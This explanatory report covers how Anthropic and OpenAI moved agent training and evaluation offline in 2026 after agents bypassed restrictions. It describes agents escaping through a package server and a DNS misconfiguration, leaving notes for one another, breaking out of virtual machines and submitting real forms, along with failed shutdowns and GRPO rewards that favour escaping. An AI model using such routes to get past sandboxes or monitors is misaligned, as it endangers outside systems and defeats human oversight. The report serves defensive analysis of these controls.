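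Withholding a browser and write permissions did not prevent the Hugging Face breach, because agents got around those limits through the package server. An offline snapshot of the packages would have closed that route, as long as nothing else the agents could reach had an outside connection. The agents could still have attacked the server and left notes on it. To prevent that, OpenAI would have needed to give each run its own copy of the server, or at least stop agents from saving anything to it, which most package installations don't need to do.

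Blocking writes would have interfered very little with the form and upload tasks. Haiku's instructions prohibited submitting the form, so the task can't have required it. A developer who wants to test the last step can use a copy of the form that stores the answers locally. The agents with the spreadsheet needed only a shared folder rather than a public website, and the agent trying to get something to cite already had its data.

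The university's tool is harder to replace. Using it meant sending data to an outside server, so a ban on write requests would have blocked the legitimate request as well as the harmful ones. If the university shares the tool's software, the developer can run it in a neighbouring container, where a break-in would affect only the developer's own machine. If not, a filter could allow only the kinds of request the tool normally accepts. Anthropic says its new detection and blocking tools stopped all the reported October cases in tests, though a filter will naturally do well on cases its designers already know.

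A read-only rule would not have stopped the agent from collecting the fee-restricted data, because collecting it changed nothing. A narrow list of approved sites would keep the agent away from most such data but might also block the source it needs. If the task depends on a particular paid source, the developer can buy access and leave the task unchanged.

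## Training and testing without the live internet

Choosing permissions task by task takes a lot of work, and one wrong setting can put outsiders at risk. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took the simpler approach of withdrawing live access from whole categories of work.

### The October cut-offs

On 9 October, Anthropic published the cases in which Claude had submitted real forms and run commands on outside servers. The same day, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, it restricted live access across its internal evaluations and dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. The public ones are presumably benchmarks that other developers also run. If so, when Anthropic drops one, outsiders lose a score they could have compared with other companies' results.

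Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, notes that, beyond the problems in evaluations, Claude had also worked around site restrictions in internal use. Anthropic is repairing or removing training environments that reward a model for getting around the limits of its tools. It is also extending its alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) from coding to web search and computer use.

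On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models, the most advanced ones it builds, without internet access. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI describes removing live access over several months and building an "offline world" for its agents. The offline world must have existed before the announcement, because a model got out of it on 20 September.

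Neither decision applies to released products. OpenAI's Dots, for example, are agents that browse websites and operate applications for their users, so the company is preparing agents offline for work they will do on the live internet.

Both companies describe the restrictions as temporary. Anthropic intends to keep its restrictions until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. OpenAI will wait until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget reports that the company hasn't said what those improvements would be.

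A numerical condition would be easier to check. Suppose a developer wants to be fairly sure that its agents break into outside systems in fewer than one run in 23,500, the rough figure from Anthropic's review of its cyber tests. If n runs produce no break-in, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the developer would need about 70,500 runs without a break-in (3 × 23,500). It could do that many in simulation, but the agents might behave well there because they recognise the simulation.

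### Inside OpenAI's offline world

*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the main part of the offline world is what OpenAI calls "a vast set of indexed and cached web content". A search program can find these stored pages by their contents.

Suppose an agent has to find a hotel's cancellation rules. In such a system, the agent sends a query to an internal search program, which searches the index and returns a list of stored pages. The agent opens one in its browser and reads the saved copy.

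An offline store differs from WebCache, the service that gave OpenAI's research containers controlled access to the live internet before July. An offline store can't fetch a missing page while the agent waits, so somebody has to add new pages in advance. An ordinary download program can do this without giving any agent a connection.

Agents can still use browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer without the live internet. Stored pages are enough for searching and reading, but a saved booking form can't accept a booking because no program behind it records the reservation. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* mentions simulated internet environments alongside the stored pages. The simulated environments presumably supply the applications that agents practise on.

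The agents can't contact live websites, and they can exchange messages only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. The message limit addresses a separate problem that arose in the summer, when agents in different runs left notes for one another on a shared server.

### Connections that remain

An agent can be offline while the machines around it stay connected to the internet. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reduced the connections through which its models might reach the internet. Business Standard reports that it kept some for metrics on how the machines are running, such as how busy each processor is, for logs of what programs do, and for authentication, which checks that a person or program has permission to use something.

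These services are hard to give up. Without logs, for example, the people monitoring the agents can't see what the agents have done. But a service that passes information from the training system to an outside computer is an indirect path out, as the package mirror was.

OpenAI had teams of agents running on its most capable cyber models attack its own research environments. They found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service. OpenAI also says in its public statement that the testers found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Both claims can be true, because the second does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

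The testing agents also found ways out of virtual machines, the simulated computers that separate agents from the physical machine they run on. An agent that gets out isn't automatically on the internet, but the physical machine may have more connections than the agent was supposed to have. The agents could also signal to each other through shared hardware. OpenAI has since patched software, tightened its network restrictions and reported flaws to the companies responsible. It has also added a check for models that cooperate in secret.

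OpenAI says it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". Access is arbitrary if an agent can contact any address. A program that can only send measurements to one fixed address also has a connection, but a much less useful one. The requirement therefore allows some connections, provided that agents can't turn them into general access.

Anthropic's rules for cyber evaluations also allow one connection, to the model's own API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. The rules, in place since August, call for a sandbox with no other internet access by default. Anthropic wants the API keys kept outside the test environment and the whole configuration verified before every evaluation. In the UK AISI design described earlier, the sandbox doesn't need even this link, because the program that contacts the model runs outside it.

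Anthropic acknowledges that some cyber evaluations may need internet access. For tests of unreleased models, it will work with the outside evaluators to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope.

Several barriers are better than one. In August, OpenAI described new controls meant to ensure that breaking into a single program or service would not be enough to reach the internet. But the benefit shrinks when many agents try. If an agent has a 5% chance of getting through each of two independent barriers, its chance of getting through both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If 1,000 agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9975^1000, or about 92%. If an agent that gets through can tell the others how it did it, the second escape will be much easier, which is a good reason to restrict messages between agents.

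### The escape of 20 September

The agent that got out in September exploited a wrong setting in DNS, the system that turns a website's name into the numerical address computers use. It then contacted another company's chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the agent sent at least 20 queries, including one for the capital of France.

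The direct harm was apparently slight. The chatbot's owner received some unwanted traffic but suffered no known damage. The delay in stopping the training run was more worrying. An internal monitor raised an alert, and a person acknowledged it within three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

A month earlier, OpenAI had set a rule for the most serious alerts that staff were to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule applied to this alert, OpenAI missed its own limit by at least an hour and a half. The failed automatic stop was probably a more serious weakness than the wrong setting, because any large system has undiscovered flaws, and stopping a run quickly limits the damage they cause.

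OpenAI paused training with tools on its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model that had escaped. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, said the big question was whether the company would patch the problem and restart as soon as possible, or find the root cause and fix it.

Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. Besides correcting the DNS error, OpenAI had used that time to attack its systems with its own agents and make repairs based on what they found. It has also reserved computing power to run such attacks continuously, and will consider the results when deciding whether training and evaluation can go ahead safely. But Von Arx's question is still fair, because the testers found weaknesses in so many places that the DNS error looks like one example of a wider problem, and 11 days is a short time to fix that.

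### Tasks with something missing

Moving an environment offline can make a task impossible without anyone noticing. This happened with the spreadsheet task of May 2026. The agent couldn't open the task's linked files without a connection, so it looked for a way out through the package server.

It is less clear whether missing information also led to the September escape. The agent may have turned to the chatbot for information it lacked, but asking for the capital of France looks more like a test of the connection, since any modern model can answer that without help.

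Impossible tasks can do particular damage in training. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from the spreadsheet task if all eight attempts fail. But suppose one of the eight gets around the restriction, opens the files and fills in the spreadsheet correctly. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.331, which gives:

advantage of the attempt that got out = (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331 ≈ +2.65

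The attempt that got out has an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible with eight attempts and a reward of 0 or 1, while each of the other seven has an advantage of −0.38. The update therefore strongly reinforces getting out and discourages respecting the limit. Anthropic's work on environments that reward getting around tool restrictions is aimed at this kind of mistake.

Developers can prevent much of this before training starts. If a task comes with a worked solution, they can run that solution in the same offline environment and reject the task if it fails. Liu and colleagues did something similar for coding tasks, dropping those where even the reference patch failed with the network off. The check is easy when the solution is a program, but harder for a research question, because a developer has to confirm that the stored pages contain enough evidence for the answer.

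Another remedy is to reward an agent for correctly reporting that a file is unavailable. Suppose three of the eight attempts do this and receive 1, while the attempt that got out and the four others receive 0. Those three then have an advantage of +1.29, and the one that got out has an advantage of −0.77. The developer has to know which files are missing, because an agent that could earn the reward by reporting a missing file every time would soon stop looking. The developer can arrange this by removing files from some tasks and leaving them in place in others.

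Some impossible tasks will still get through, but a developer can look for them in the results. A task that one attempt suddenly solves after weeks of failed attempts deserves a careful check before the model is rewarded.

### What the changes cost

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored code execution fairly quickly, in a more limited form. Everything else took longer because staff had to review the workloads one at a time to decide whether each could safely resume.

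On 18 August, many training runs and evaluations for Astra, then an unreleased model, were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. The company prioritized safety and alignment work in the move, which was sensible because a long pause in that work would have delayed the research needed to end the restrictions.

OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer and 11-day pause in September add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. Neither pause stopped all of its work, so it lost less time than that, although the abandoned model added to the loss. Anthropic was also affected. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their earlier roles.

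Most of this expense and delay came from changing a system already in use. A laboratory that built its environments offline from the start would avoid much of the delay, but it would still have to pay for storing and updating pages, building applications, monitoring agents and testing the barriers.

OpenAI has cut its agents off from the internet but kept some connections for the systems around them, so its researchers can presumably still work from elsewhere. This avoids most of the overhead that Steven Adler associates with separating whole data centres from the internet. However, the remaining connections leave services that an agent might exploit.

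Adler's worry about the burden on a company acting alone also applies, though less strongly, to the October decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI acted within two weeks of each other, so neither bears the expense alone. But a competitor that keeps live access avoids that expense until it has a serious incident of its own.

### Whether agents lose any ability

OpenAI says live access is unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. Its products would suffer if agents trained offline were much worse at using the web, so its decision to train them offline is weak evidence that it expects the loss to be small. The evidence is weak because OpenAI justifies the decision by the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and a company with those concerns might accept a noticeable loss.

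The academic comparisons of live and simulated search support OpenAI's position for agents that look up facts. However, they used much smaller models, and most didn't test whether agents could operate applications. Operating applications is a large part of what Dots do, and it is where there is the least evidence that practice on copies is sufficient.

Neither company appears to have published measurements showing whether its models lost capability. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that nobody knows how well OpenAI's approach will work compared with training on the open internet.

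The fair comparison described earlier, between a model trained offline and the same model trained live, is hard to justify with a frontier model because live training would bring back the risk OpenAI is trying to remove. Using a smaller model that is poor at breaking into systems would be safer, especially if it could only read web pages, but the result might not hold for larger models.

A developer can estimate how much live training might help without training any agent on the live internet. Suppose an agent trained offline completes 80 of 100 tasks in the stored environment and 65 of 100 similar tasks on real sites, where it is tested with the owners' permission and a person watching. Live training might recover some of the 15-point difference, but probably not all of it, because real sites are sometimes slow or out of service whatever the agent has learned. OpenAI's claim includes the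 word "most", so it is compatible with tests like this one.
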